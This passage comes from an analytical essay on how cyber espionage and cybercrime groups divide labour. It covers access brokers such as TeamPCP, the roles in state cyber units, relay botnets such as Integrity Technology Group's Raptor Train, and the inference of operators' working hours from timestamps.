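A 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns*, presents evidence that two Chinese groups did something similar. Trend Micro calls the groups Earth Estries and Earth Naga. On January 22, 2025, Earth Estries probably broke into a web server at a government agency in Southeast Asia. About eight weeks later, it began installing ShadowPad, a backdoor that several Chinese groups use, on other machines at the agency. The ShadowPad control server matched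 infrastructure that Trend Micro had already linked to Earth Naga.

Trend Micro had seen the same pattern at a mobile phone retailer in the Asia-Pacific region in November 2024. An earlier attempt there, in late 2023, failed when Trend Micro's software blocked Earth Naga's tools during installation. Earth Estries did more here than a typical broker, because it had already spread through the network and could give its partner access close to the valuable machines.

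Trend Micro called a case a collaboration only if one group's malware arrived in the same process or network session as the other's, there was no sign that one group had hijacked the other, and the later malware or its servers belonged to a different group. It distinguished these cases from looser ones in which two groups happen to use the same hole in a public server, from joint attacks through a compromised supplier, and from cases in which one group prepares a ready-to-use machine for another.

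The assumption that these are two groups is weak, because analysts define a group by its tools, servers and habits, and two such clusters could be two teams in one office. A common supplier like Moran and Bennett's "digital quartermaster" could also have given Earth Estries both the backdoor and the server. Either way, someone in the Chinese system is letting work that starts with one set of tools continue with another. Trend Micro knew of only a few cases and thought the arrangement was probably limited to a small circle. It also mentions a report by the security company ESET that malware from Gamaredon, a Russian group, had installed a tool belonging to Turla, the FSB unit behind Snake, but Trend Micro could not confirm this.

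### TeamPCP

TeamPCP stole more access than it could use. It became known in late 2025 and specialized in supply chain attacks, which plant malware in software that other organizations install. In March 2026 it published a malicious version of the free security scanner Trivy that collected passwords and cloud keys from the systems that ran it. The group then used stolen credentials to tamper with more software, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for only about three hours.

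According to Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns*, the campaign yielded an estimated 500,000 sets of credentials. At a minute per set, one person would need more than 8,300 hours to check them all, or about four years of full-time work, and many of the passwords would stop working long before the person finished.

So TeamPCP looked for partners. In late March it announced an alliance with Vect, a new ransomware group, that was supposed to let Vect attack every organization compromised through Trivy and LiteLLM. By April, according to Dataminr, it was repeatedly saying that it wanted to focus on providing access to others. It also worked with the extortion group Lapsus$, which listed the security company Checkmarx as a victim. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* concludes with moderate confidence that TeamPCP supplied access to several groups, citing evidence that includes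 a transfer of stolen GitHub data to Lapsus$ at $95,000. Google also found that TeamPCP sold stolen data directly or worked through extortion partners, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The same article covers a separate group that used AI agents to harvest credentials.

TeamPCP tried buying access as well. In May, after the source code of its self-spreading malware appeared online, it offered $1,000 to whoever used the code for the largest supply chain attack. It called the prize a participation trophy and promised to pay far more for any useful access that contestants obtained. That month, it also announced that it now co-owned BreachForums and would handle disputes there, according to MITRE's *TeamPCP* (2026). Because TeamPCP is itself a seller, this arrangement gives buyers little protection.

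The partnerships produced less than the groups had announced. Sophos reported at least one confirmed Vect ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. But a bug in Vect's software permanently destroyed any file over 128 kilobytes, which gives victims little reason to pay for a decryption key. TeamPCP then said it had never used Vect's software, only its own, called CipherForce. MITRE lists CipherForce as a partner, while Sophos treats it as TeamPCP's own brand, which fits the group's statement better. Stolen data doesn't always sell, either. Lapsus$ gave away an archive it said came from the drugmaker AstraZeneca after failing to find a buyer, according to SANS ISC, a security monitoring center.

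In August 2026, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offenses. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and that the group paid them in cryptocurrency for their roles (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The police called TeamPCP a highly organized syndicate, but *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Google analyst Austin Larsen, who considers it a community of skilled peers with one central figure. Members of several extortion groups talked daily on the same chat server, which supports Larsen's view. It also means that some of these hand-offs were between acquaintances, who didn't need a forum or escrow.

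### How much criminals outsource

Security companies often describe brokers as essential to cybercrime. The niche products that van Wegberg and colleagues found on anonymous markets suggest that brokers are less essential than this, but the data end in 2017, and brokers now trade mainly on forums and in private.

The visible market for access is still small. ZeroFox counted 620 listings worldwide in the first quarter of 2025 and about 370 in the first quarter of 2026. It attributes the decline to police seizures of forums, a move to private channels, and ransomware groups gaining more of their access themselves. The share of listings that mention a private messaging tool rose from 2.2% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025.

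Mandiant investigates breaches at the victims' end, so its data also covers private deals. In 2025, only 9% of its cases involved one group that specialized in getting in and another that did the rest, up from 4% in 2022. According to Kutscher, attackers got in through an earlier compromise by another group in 30% of ransomware intrusions, up from 15% in 2024, but in only 10% of intrusions overall.

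These figures miss some purchases. If an affiliate buys a password and logs in with it, Mandiant may record the way in as stolen credentials, which accounted for another 9% of intrusions. Even if criminals had bought all those passwords, the total would be 19%. Mandiant could also mistake a broker and buyer who use the same tools for one group, or one organization with two sets of tools for two groups.

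On this evidence, most intruders still break in themselves, and buying access is common mainly in ransomware. Hand-offs have become more frequent in Mandiant's cases while public listings have declined, as van Wegberg and colleagues' theory predicts for a product whose quality a stranger can't easily check.

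## Operators, analysts and the staff who run their servers

After a hacking unit gains access to a network, operators find out what it contains, reach the right machines and avoid discovery until the work is finished. This sometimes takes years. Analysts tell the operators what to look for and interpret what they bring back, and infrastructure managers supply the servers that carry the operators' commands.

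### The operator's cycle

An operator repeats the same cycle. They look at what is visible from a machine they control, such as who uses it and which other machines it can reach. They decide what to try, issue a command and read the result, which shows them where to look next. They also record which accounts still work, which machines hold their software and which files they have already copied. Without these notes, a colleague who took over would repeat work, and nobody could clean up properly. Some groups build part of the record-keeping into their tools. Gamaredon, for example, labels each build of its malware so that its operators can tell which set of targets it belongs to, according to TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), published by Trend Micro.

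Deciding what to do takes the most judgment, because almost any action leaves traces. The operator usually knows what a command will do, but not how closely anyone is watching. Something routine on one company's network may set off an alarm on another's. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, cites Rob Joyce, who once led the hacking unit of the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency. Joyce thought success depends above all on knowing a network better than its owners do. Smeets adds that operators also need a good sense of what the victim's security products detect.

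The decision resembles a bet. Let g be the value of what an action would gain, p the extra chance that it gets the intruder caught, and V the value of everything that discovery would destroy. The action is worth taking only if

g > pV.

If the access is worth 100 and a search carries a 2% risk of discovery, the search has to yield something worth more than 2. Small risks also add up. An operator who takes a 1% risk with each action has about a 61% chance of remaining undiscovered after 50 actions, but only 13% after 200. An operator who wants to stay for years therefore has to forgo many tempting actions.

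V often extends beyond one network, because other campaigns may depend on the same implant. An operator who thinks only of the current target will underestimate V and take too many risks. This may be one reason some FSB operators deployed Snake so hastily.

### How state units divide the work

A ransomware affiliate may explore the network, choose the files and issue every command alone. Large state units separate these jobs. The U.S. Defense Department publishes descriptions of its cyber work roles, including those that U.S. Cyber Command uses for its operations. Five of them show how the work passes from one person to another:

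| Work role | Main task | What the person passes on |
|---|---|---|
| On-net operator | Issues commands inside the target's network | Files, and notes on the network |
| Exploitation analyst | Studies the network and works out routes through it | A plan for the operator |
| Developer | Writes and repairs tools | Working software |
| Language analyst | Translates and interprets foreign material | Text that other analysts can use |
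| Planner | Fits the operation to the commander's aims and other units' work | Objectives and timing |

Cyber Command's main force had 133 teams and about 6,200 people when it reached full strength in 2018, an average of about 47 per team. Roughly half the teams defend networks. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that advanced cyber training can take a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per person.

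*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) also lists testers, system administrators, and support staff who register accounts or buy tools from companies. "Targeteers" nominate targets, estimate the harm to bystanders and check that two units won't interfere with each other. Strategists consider whether an operation would achieve anything, since Cyber Command could, for instance, wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iran's foreign policy.

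Lawyers help plan operations. In 2016 Cyber Command planned Operation Glowing Symphony to disrupt the Islamic State's use of the internet. Legal experts helped specify whom to notify, what the mission checklist should contain and how to authorize the operation. Lawyers have to understand the technical plan early because malware that spreads by itself is hard to recall.

These reviews raise the coordination cost C(n). A criminal who sees an opening can use it at once, while an operator in a unit like this may need a new plan and approval. Smeets thinks Russian units work under fewer legal and organizational constraints than most Western ones, which would let their operators act sooner. But he says he does not know how Russia authorizes operations.

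### Why Smeets puts people before tools

More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, but relatively few have carried out disruptive or destructive operations. To explain why, Smeets divides what a command needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organizational structure, and ranks people first. In an interview, he calls zero-days perhaps the least important element.

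He also argues that known flaws are often enough. In December 2016, the Russian group Sandworm cut power in part of Ukraine in an attack that exploited a known weakness in Siemens equipment at a substation. Manufacturers of industrial control systems took an average of 150 days to fix flaws, and their customers could take much longer to install the fixes. During that delay, an attacker who understands the target can exploit a known flaw instead of finding a new one.

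Smeets also distinguishes between causing some damage somewhere and causing a particular effect at a particular time. He compares the first, easier task to smashing the window of any parked car to grab a handbag. Taking the bag from a specific car at 2 p.m., while it is moving, requires far more knowledge and preparation. Cyber operations of the second kind have many steps, and any of them can fail. If an operation has five steps that each succeed 80% of the time, it succeeds about 33% of the time. Sabotaging physical equipment also takes expertise that hackers rarely have. The United States and Israel needed nuclear scientists to build a replica of part of Iran's nuclear plant so they could test Stuxnet, the malware that damaged the plant's centrifuges.

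States have trouble training operators. Some have believed that a six-week course is enough, while others have concluded that it takes at least a year. Many of the best hackers taught themselves when young, and that experience is hard to turn into a curriculum. Armed forces value standard procedures, but hackers often succeed by trying something unexpected. Skills also fade, so a unit that managed a difficult operation once may not be able to repeat it ten years later, even with the same staff.

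Practice would help, but some commands are allowed little of it. Smeets notes that German and Dutch cyber commands need a parliamentary mandate for operations and can't operate in peacetime. The Dutch command had never deployed independently when he gave the interview. Such units train on ranges, which are imitation networks. Many European ranges cost a few million dollars, compared with about a billion for one that the U.S. Army was developing. Smeets considers close integration with an intelligence service, as in Britain's National Cyber Force, a sign of strength because it gives people real work every day. But a review of his book published by American University notes that mixing military work with espionage increases the risk of exposure.

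The best counterexamples are WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive outbreaks in 2017 that North Korean and Russian state hackers launched using exploits leaked from American intelligence. Smeets concedes that neither would probably have spread so far without those exploits, but neither required precision. WannaCry earned its makers very little, and NotPetya even hit Russian organizations. His ranking therefore seems sound for targeted operations and weaker for indiscriminate ones, where a single powerful exploit can replace a lot of skill.

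His evidence is also limited because he has never held a security clearance, and former officials sometimes tell him that secret operations would overturn his conclusions. But people with clearances disagree with each other. Ash Carter, a former U.S. defense secretary, thought Cyber Command's options against the Islamic State were limited and often ineffective, while some generals considered the same campaign a success.

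### Choosing targets and reading what comes back

In espionage, analysts work both before and after the operator's break-in. They start with something the government wants to know, then work out who holds the answer and which of those organizations is easiest to enter. The best victim may be useful only for the access it gives to other targets. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a database of computers belonging to network engineers and administrators around the world, because these people manage other people's data. In 2010 and 2011 it broke into Belgacom, a Belgian telecommunications company whose customers included the European Commission and Parliament. From there, it could secretly intercept the communications of targets using smartphones while traveling.

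Other services choose targets in a similar way. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, of Google's threat intelligence group, describe suspected Chinese hackers breaking into American law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and providers of online software. The researchers thought the stolen data could help developers find new zero-days, and that the access could give the hackers a way into the victims' customers. In the first half of 2026, the GRU hackers known as APT28 or Pawn Storm targeted a national weather service as well as a defense ministry and border police. TrendAI points out that weather data feeds drone and artillery planning, which somebody had to know to see the weather service as a military target.

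Reading stolen data can take much longer than stealing it. The GRU took two days to get 50,000 emails from Clinton's campaign chairman. One analyst spending 30 seconds on each would need about 417 hours to read them, or more than ten working weeks. Searching by name or subject shortens the job, but only if the analyst knows which names matter. Smeets therefore considers specialists in the target's country, culture or organization essential, along with technical analysts.

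Analysts can also combine data from several victims. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), Chinese state-sponsored hackers have broken into telecommunications, transportation, lodging, government and military networks. The stolen data can help Chinese intelligence identify targets and track their communications. For example, hotel bookings combined with call records may show who met whom, which neither the hotel nor the phone company would see from its own stolen data.

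Some material loses its value sooner than the rest. Smeets mentions reports of Russian hackers gaining access to surveillance cameras in Ukraine, which could help drone crews find troops. Footage from those cameras may be worthless the next day, while a treaty draft can stay useful for months. Analysts also send questions back to operators. If a document refers to an attachment that the operator didn't copy, somebody has to decide whether it justifies risking discovery with another search. When the analyst and operator are different people, often one knows the value g and the other knows the risk p.

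Some groups put much less effort into analysis. TrendAI considers most recent North Korean espionage opportunistic, a byproduct of intrusions carried out mainly for money. Criminals have usually had even fewer analysts. Smeets says that ransomware groups used to steal gigabytes of files from companies whose language they couldn't read and had no practical way to find out what the files contained, which limited what they could threaten to publish.

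### Keeping servers available and separate

An infrastructure manager has to provide servers before the operator needs them. Smeets distinguishes control infrastructure, such as phishing domains and the servers that send commands to malware, from preparatory infrastructure, such as target databases and training ranges. After a failed operation, a group usually abandons its control infrastructure but keeps its preparatory infrastructure. Besides renting servers, some organizations run whole operations just to take over legitimate web servers for use in later ones.

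Server preparations can reveal a group's plans. The servers Pawn Storm used to exploit a Microsoft Office flaw in early 2026 were registered about two weeks before anyone disclosed the flaw. TrendAI took this as evidence that the group had held the exploit in reserve.

Managers also try to keep campaigns apart. If the same server controls malware at two ministries, investigators who find it at one can look for it at the other. Turla, the FSB unit behind Snake, also runs a malware family called Kazuar, whose current version can keep each group of victims separate. Separation takes more work, however, because someone has to pay for each extra server, configure it and remember what it is for.

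TrendAI describes hundreds of rented servers around the world that North Koreans use to control malware, host cryptocurrency scams, experiment with AI and reach sites such as LinkedIn. They usually manage these servers through intermediaries, but sometimes connect directly from IP addresses assigned to North Korea, which reveals their origin. The groups are hard to tell apart because their tools and servers overlap. TrendAI suggests that independent cells may share one malware kit while each has to finance itself. In that case, sharing would save each cell from paying its own developers, but nobody would have much authority to keep the cells' servers separate.

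The GRU had its own server department. Many Chinese groups now leave this work to outsiders.

### Relay networks for hire

In May 2024 Mandiant described what it called operational relay box networks, which are made up of rented servers, hijacked devices such as home routers, or both. An operator's traffic passes through several of these machines and usually exits near the target, so it seems to come from an ordinary local connection. According to CyberScoop's *Chinese-linked hacking units increasingly use ‘ORBs’ to obfuscate espionage, researchers say*, Mandiant found that contractors or other administrators in China run the networks, rather than the government hacking units themselves. According to Dark Reading's *Chinese 'ORB' Networks Conceal APTs, Render Static IoCs Irrelevant*, the administrators could instead work elsewhere in the Chinese government.

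One of the networks, Spacehop, consisted of commercially rented servers. MITRE ATT&CK's *SPACEHOP Activity* (2025) lists two Chinese groups, APT5 and Ke3chang, among its users and dates its activity from January 2019 to May 2024. Another, Florahox, combined rented servers with hijacked devices, including old routers. MITRE ATT&CK's *FLORAHOX Activity* notes that several groups used the network and that its own administrators managed the rented servers.

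The administrators mainly supply fresh addresses. Defenders block an address once they connect it with an attack, so it soon loses its value. Mandiant found that an address could last as little as 31 days, Computer Weekly reports, and that contractors seemed to compete on how much of their network they could replace each month. Mandiant analyst Michael Raggi gave the example of a network with 200,000 to 300,000 addresses that turns over every 60 to 90 days. That would require roughly 2,200 to 5,000 new addresses a day. No staff could take over that many devices by hand, so software has to take over most of them, and the staff maintain the software.

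Infrastructure is therefore a specialty with its own developers and testers. Cisco Talos describes a Chinese group, UAT-7810, whose main task is probably to build and maintain a relay network called LapDogs for others, including a group Talos calls UAT-5918. In 2026 UAT-7810 was working on a new version of its custom malware. It had also written a small program to test whether basic functions worked on one type of device, perhaps because it did not fully trust its own software there. LapDogs is fairly small. The security company SecurityScorecard found just over 1,000 infected devices, according to Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA. Talos treats UAT-7810 and UAT-5918 as separate groups, but others have found that their tools overlap, so they could belong to one organization.

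In *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in nine other countries conclude that most China-linked hackers now use covert networks of hacked devices. Previously, these hackers tended to obtain their own servers. The agencies also cite evidence that Chinese security companies create and maintain the networks, and say that several groups could be using the same one.

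### Integrity Technology Group

The most detailed public case involves Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing. It ran a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that security researchers named Raptor Train. *People’s Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024), an advisory from the FBI and other agencies, says the botnet had been active since mid-2021 and contained more than 260,000 devices in June 2024, including routers, cameras and storage devices. Software found vulnerable devices and infected them automatically.

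A database on the botnet's management servers held more than 1.2 million records. It listed over 385,000 different American devices, of which about 126,000 were active in June 2024. About two-thirds had therefore dropped out within roughly three years, which gives some idea of how many lost devices the job involves replacing.

Integrity Technology Group supplied infrastructure and, in the FBI's view, also employed operators. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes an online application, labeled with the company's public brand KRLab, that let customers log in, choose infected devices and send them commands. The FBI concluded that the company was also responsible for the intrusions of Flax Typhoon, a group that had attacked government agencies, universities and companies in Taiwan and elsewhere.

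Staff used the same Beijing internet addresses to manage the botnet and to reach the systems behind Flax Typhoon's intrusions, so evidence about one led investigators to the other. In September 2024, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had taken control of the botnet's servers and sent commands that disabled the malware. Someone tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic, but failed.

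The United States sanctioned the company in January 2025, Britain in December 2025 and the European Union on March 16, 2026. *EU sanctions Chinese and Iranian actors over cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the EU held that the company had supported operations that compromised more than 65,000 devices in six member states in 2022 and 2023. The EU also listed i-SOON, under its formal name Anxun, and two of i-SOON's founders. The French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026) calls such firms a private ecosystem that equips the hackers who attack Europe. Insurance Journal reported that China's foreign ministry objected to the sanctions. The NCSC advisory of April 2026 says that new networks still appear regularly, so the sanctions have evidently not ended the trade.

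### The price of sharing

As with shared malware, sharing a relay network saves each customer labor but exposes it to the others' risks. Suppose that a network takes M months of labor a year, that k groups share it equally, and that each group has an independent chance q of leading defenders to it during the year. If losing the network costs each group L months of work, the expected yearly cost per group is

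M/k + L[1 − (1 − q)^k].

With invented values of M = 24, L = 20 and q = 10%, the costs in months are:

| Groups sharing | Labor per group | Expected loss per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2.0 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.8 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 16.3 | 17.8 |

Four groups is the best of these options. But if the supplier restores service quickly enough that L falls to 5, the burden on each group is lower with eight groups than with four, about 5.8 months instead of 7.7. Contractors therefore have good reason to compete on how fast they replace devices.

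The loss depends greatly on what defenders find. Losing one exposed router barely affects the customers, because the supplier was going to replace it anyway. Investigators also learn little from the router about who was behind the traffic. Raggi said they can conclude only that a certain group used the network during a certain period, since another group may have been using the same address at the same time. Shared suppliers also make it harder to interpret the evidence that Trend Micro used to distinguish Earth Estries from Earth Naga, which the company associates with Flax Typhoon.

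Whoever controls the management servers, however, can cut off every customer at once, as the FBI did, and may find records of what customers did. The public documents on Integrity Technology Group show that one discovery can interrupt service for everyone and expose the supplier. It could also reveal the identities of several customers, but the documents do not name any other customers or say whether the FBI identified them. A group can limit the damage by spreading its work over several networks, but it then has to pay more suppliers and keep track of which operation uses which network.

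## What timestamps reveal about working hours and shifts

Groups that share malware and relay networks are hard to tell apart by their tools or addresses, so investigators also look at when they work. Timestamps can suggest a group's office hours and days off, where it is based, and sometimes whether a person or a program wrote a command.

### Where the times come from

Most jobs in a campaign leave times of their own, but the clocks are not equally trustworthy:

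| Timestamp | Whose work it dates | Whose clock sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Compile time, when source code became a working malware file | Developer | The developer's computer |
| Registration of a domain | Infrastructure manager | The company that sells the domain |
| Log-in or command | Operator | The victim's machine, or a control server |
| Email or chat message | Anyone | The service that carries it |

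Timestamp evidence is strongest when times from several jobs agree. *Operation Cloud Hopper*, a PwC study with the defense company BAE Systems, found that the hacking group APT10 compiled malware, registered domains and carried out most of its intrusion activity at times that fit a working pattern in China's time zone. Anyone faking this pattern would have had to do so consistently across all three kinds of work. The researchers also considered how closely the group's targets matched Chinese interests.

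Analysts have to exclude activity that software generates automatically. An implant may contact its control server every hour, even while its operators are asleep. The increase in Snake activity during working hours in Ryazan is informative because it stands out from the automated background activity.

### From hours to a time zone

To infer a time zone, an analyst converts every time to UTC, the international reference time, and counts the activity in each hour of the day. The analyst then tries each possible offset from UTC to see which one puts the most activity in a normal working day. If c(h) is the number of commands in hour h, the number that fall between 09:00 and 18:00 at an offset of z hours is

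S(z) = Σ c(h), summed over the hours h for which 9 ≤ (h + z) mod 24 < 18.

The "mod 24" makes the clock start again at midnight. The offset with the highest S(z) fits best.

Suppose that investigators recover 100 commands, 80 of them from between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC. At UTC+8, the time in China and Singapore, those nine hours run from 09:00 to 18:00. At UTC+7, the time in Thailand and Vietnam, they run from 08:00 to 17:00, which is just as ordinary a day. If the commands are spread evenly within the busy period and evenly outside it, the scores are:

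| Offset | Commands between 09:00 and 18:00 | Commands between 08:00 and 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| UTC+3 | 42 | 50 |
| UTC+7 | 72 | 80 |
| UTC+8 | 80 | 72 |
| UTC+9 | 72 | 65 |

The choice between UTC+7 and UTC+8 depends entirely on when the analyst thinks people start work. The data are evidence against Moscow (UTC+3), where the busy period would begin at 04:00.

Lunch breaks, clock changes and days off can also help show where operators work. A dip in activity between 04:00 and 05:00 UTC would be a noon lunch break at UTC+8 but an early one at UTC+7. Office hours shift by an hour against UTC in countries that change their clocks in spring and autumn, but not in China. Days off help distinguish countries whose clocks are close together. Tehran is only half an hour ahead of Moscow, but Iran's main day of rest is Friday.

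The 100 commands also amount to fewer than 100 independent observations. An operator may issue 30 in one sitting, so 80 commands could come from three mornings' work. It is safer to count, for each hour of the day, the days on which the group was active.

Inferring time zones from timestamps can work well with enough people. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (2026) does this for online communities using hourly activity counts alone. The method is accurate because pooling many users averages out their odd hours. A hacking team may have only three or four operators, so one who regularly works late can change the result.

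### APT41's two sets of hours

Even if analysts get the time zone right, they may not know whom the operators were working for. APT41 is a Chinese group that spies for the state and also steals from video game companies for its own profit. Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation*, which FireEye first published in 2019, divides the group's activity since 2012 by type of victim. Operators worked on targets outside the games industry mostly between 14:00 and 22:00 China time, and on gaming targets mostly between 18:00 and 07:00. Mandiant took this as some indication that members were moonlighting, doing state work as their day job and stealing for themselves at night.

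The compile times fit this pattern less closely. Across all the group's malware, they suggested average working hours of 10:00 to 23:00. The times for samples suspected of being used to make money skewed toward 19:00 to midnight, but they overlapped considerably with those for espionage files between 15:00 and 19:00. Developers evidently built some of the crime tools during the hours associated with state work.

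Mandiant warned that the data cover several years and do not represent a daily schedule. The gaming period is 13 hours long, so probably nobody worked all of it night after night. For example, one operator who worked until midnight in 2013 and another who started at 01:00 in 2018 would together fill much of it. The two periods also overlap from 18:00 to 22:00. The hours from 14:00 to 22:00 are not a standard office day either, although Mandiant considered the group's activity consistent with the "996" schedule common at Chinese technology companies (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week).

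Moonlighting also requires the same people to have done both jobs, but two crews sharing tools could have produced the same hours. There is some evidence against two separate crews, because one email address sent phishing messages to a Taiwanese newspaper in August 2016 and to a cryptocurrency exchange in June 2018. The operators may also have chosen the late hours because fewer of the gaming companies' staff would be watching. Most of those companies were in East and Southeast Asia, where it is night at about the same time as in China. Moonlighting is still the more natural explanation for a group that began with video games and later took on what looks like state work, but the hours alone do not establish it.

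### Office hours and real shifts

Long hours of activity don't necessarily mean that a group works in shifts. In a real shift system, one worker takes over from another so that a seat is never empty. A week has 168 hours, so with a 40-hour working week, one seat needs

168 / 40 = 4.2 people

before leave. If everyone is away for six weeks a year, the number rises to about 4.7. Eight-hour shifts also mean 21 hand-offs a week for each seat.

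Most espionage doesn't justify this expense, because the documents will usually still be available the next morning, but it makes more sense when somebody is waiting for the result. Aid (2013), in *Inside the NSA's ultra-secret China hacking group*, reported that the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), had about 600 operators working rotating shifts, 24 hours a day and seven days a week, in the Remote Operations Center (ROC) at the agency's Maryland headquarters. Aid relied on confidential sources, but an internal NSA newsletter from 2006, published in The Intercept's *The ROC* (2019), supports his account of round-the-clock work. In it, the center described a "24/7 operations pace" and listed real-time help with capturing terrorists among its tasks.

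If all 600 operators worked 40 hours a week, spread evenly over day and night, about 143 would be on duty at any moment. The real number probably varied, since neither source says the night shifts were as large as the day shifts. Aid also listed smaller TAO units in Hawaii, Georgia, Texas and near Denver. Distant sites can extend coverage without anyone working at night. In winter, Hawaii is five hours behind Maryland, so two teams working from 09:00 to 17:00 local time would cover 13 hours. To a victim, this could look like two shifts in one building.

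Chinese investigators describe TAO as keeping hours much closer to those of an ordinary office. In 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) accused the unit of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, an aerospace and defense research university in Xi'an. According to a translation in Pekingnology's *How Beijing determines US hacked Chinese university, INFRASTRUCTURE, & ~80 countries*, CVERC inferred the attackers' hours from their use of tools that have to be operated by hand. It put 98% of the attacks between 09:00 and 16:00 U.S. Eastern Time and found none on American weekends. Those weekday hours make up only 21% of the week, so the pattern is very unlikely to be chance.

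CVERC's evidence from holidays is weaker than it looks. It reported no attacks on four days, three for Memorial Day and one for Independence Day. But two of the Memorial Day dates fell on a weekend, when the attackers never worked. If they were active on half of all ordinary weekdays, there would be a one in four chance of seeing no attacks on the other two days. The lack of attacks over Christmas adds some support. However, the attackers made one of their mistakes at 17:36 Beijing time on May 16, or 05:36 in Maryland. That is an odd time for a team that supposedly kept office hours, though it may belong to the 2% of attacks outside those hours.

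Nobody outside China has confirmed the account. The researcher Lina Lau, writing as inversecos, collected the Chinese findings in *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025) and stressed that they remain unverified. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) notes that some researchers were doubtful because one of the tools was more than ten years old and had leaked more than five years earlier. Someone else could therefore have used it. When The Washington Times (2025) asked the NSA about Lau's work, an official criticized China's hacking but did not deny the intrusion. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, since intelligence agencies often avoid confirming or denying such things.

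If CVERC is right about who was responsible, its findings are still compatible with Aid's, because a center that never closes can assign a university to a day team and keep its night shifts for urgent work. CVERC said it had identified 13 attackers, enough to staff three positions around the clock, but it saw nothing close to continuous activity. One victim's logs show only how the attackers staffed that operation, and the rest of the unit may work quite differently.

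### Iranian timesheets

In October 2025, internal documents from APT35, an Iranian group also known as Charming Kitten, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. They allow a rare comparison of outsiders' inferences with a hacking unit's own records. According to DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025), the group belongs to the intelligence organization of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its operators filed monthly reviews that listed their hours, completed tasks and phishing success rates, and supervisors added comments.

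The security company CloudSEK extracted hours for several members of staff. The weekly figures below are the monthly ones multiplied by 12/52:

| Job | Recorded hours in a month | Approximate hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| First operator | 202 | 47 |
| Second operator, who also took leave | 165 | 38 |
| Third operator, who also took leave | 164 | 38 |
| Network specialist | 150 | 35 |
| Phishing campaign manager | 150 | 35 |
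| Website intrusion specialist | 55 | 13 |
| Penetration tester | 44 | 10 |

An analyst who saw only the group's activity might have guessed that it was a salaried office in Tehran, and the timesheets largely support this. The office manager kept regular hours with some overtime, and the three operators worked roughly full-time. Together the operators recorded 531 hours, too few to cover even one seat around the clock for a 30-day month, which takes 720. Gaps in the badge numbers suggest that the unit had other staff whose timesheets did not leak, and they could have worked nights.

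Much of the work would have left no commands in victims' logs. The campaign manager was present for 180 hours and recorded 150 of them as operational, spent mostly on buying domains and SIM cards, setting up advertising accounts and preparing social media posts. A malware developer spent time building a practice network. The two people with 44 and 55 hours may have been part-time, or may have recorded only some of their work. Their command times could not show whether they were part-time, because a full-time employee with other duties might leave the same traces.

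DomainTools goes further and reports that staff entry and exit times align precisely with phishing campaigns and bursts of attacks on email servers. It infers that staff worked synchronized shifts at a secure site. Comparing the two sets of times would be an excellent test of timestamp analysis if both covered the same people on the same days. But people who arrive together, attack while they are there and go home are keeping office hours. Shifts would produce staggered arrivals, with one group taking over as another leaves.

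It would also be circular to use the fit between the group's operational hours and Tehran time to confirm that the method works, because CloudSEK listed that fit as one reason to believe the leak was genuine. Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed*, which draws on the outlet's own review of documents from the unit, says that the origin of the GitHub leak was not immediately clear. The timesheets are a better check because they record attendance directly. If they are genuine, they confirm the broad picture of a staffed office, but they also show that activity in victims' networks is a poor measure of how much labor a unit uses.

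### False clocks, scattered teams and the victim's night

*A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) rates time-zone analysis as circumstantial evidence that attackers can easily distort, while *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* treats activity times as difficult to counterfeit. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Reddit users, unlike hackers, have no reason to disguise when they are awake. The difficulty of faking a timestamp also depends on its type. Developers control the clocks on their own computers, so they can easily fake a compile time. To leave false times in a victim's logs, a group has to act at those hours, and an office that did this by hand for years would need people willing to work nights.

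Timestamps can mislead even when nobody has forged them. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examines attackers who hijack an employee's email account and use it to send phishing messages. In 147 of 180 incidents (82%), the messages went out during the account owner's usual hours, so the offset method would often locate the victim instead of the attacker. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) found that companies received far more malware during working hours than outside them, and suggested that malware that needs a victim to activate it is more common during those hours. The times of commands run inside the network are therefore better evidence of an operator's working hours than the times of the phishing emails that preceded them.

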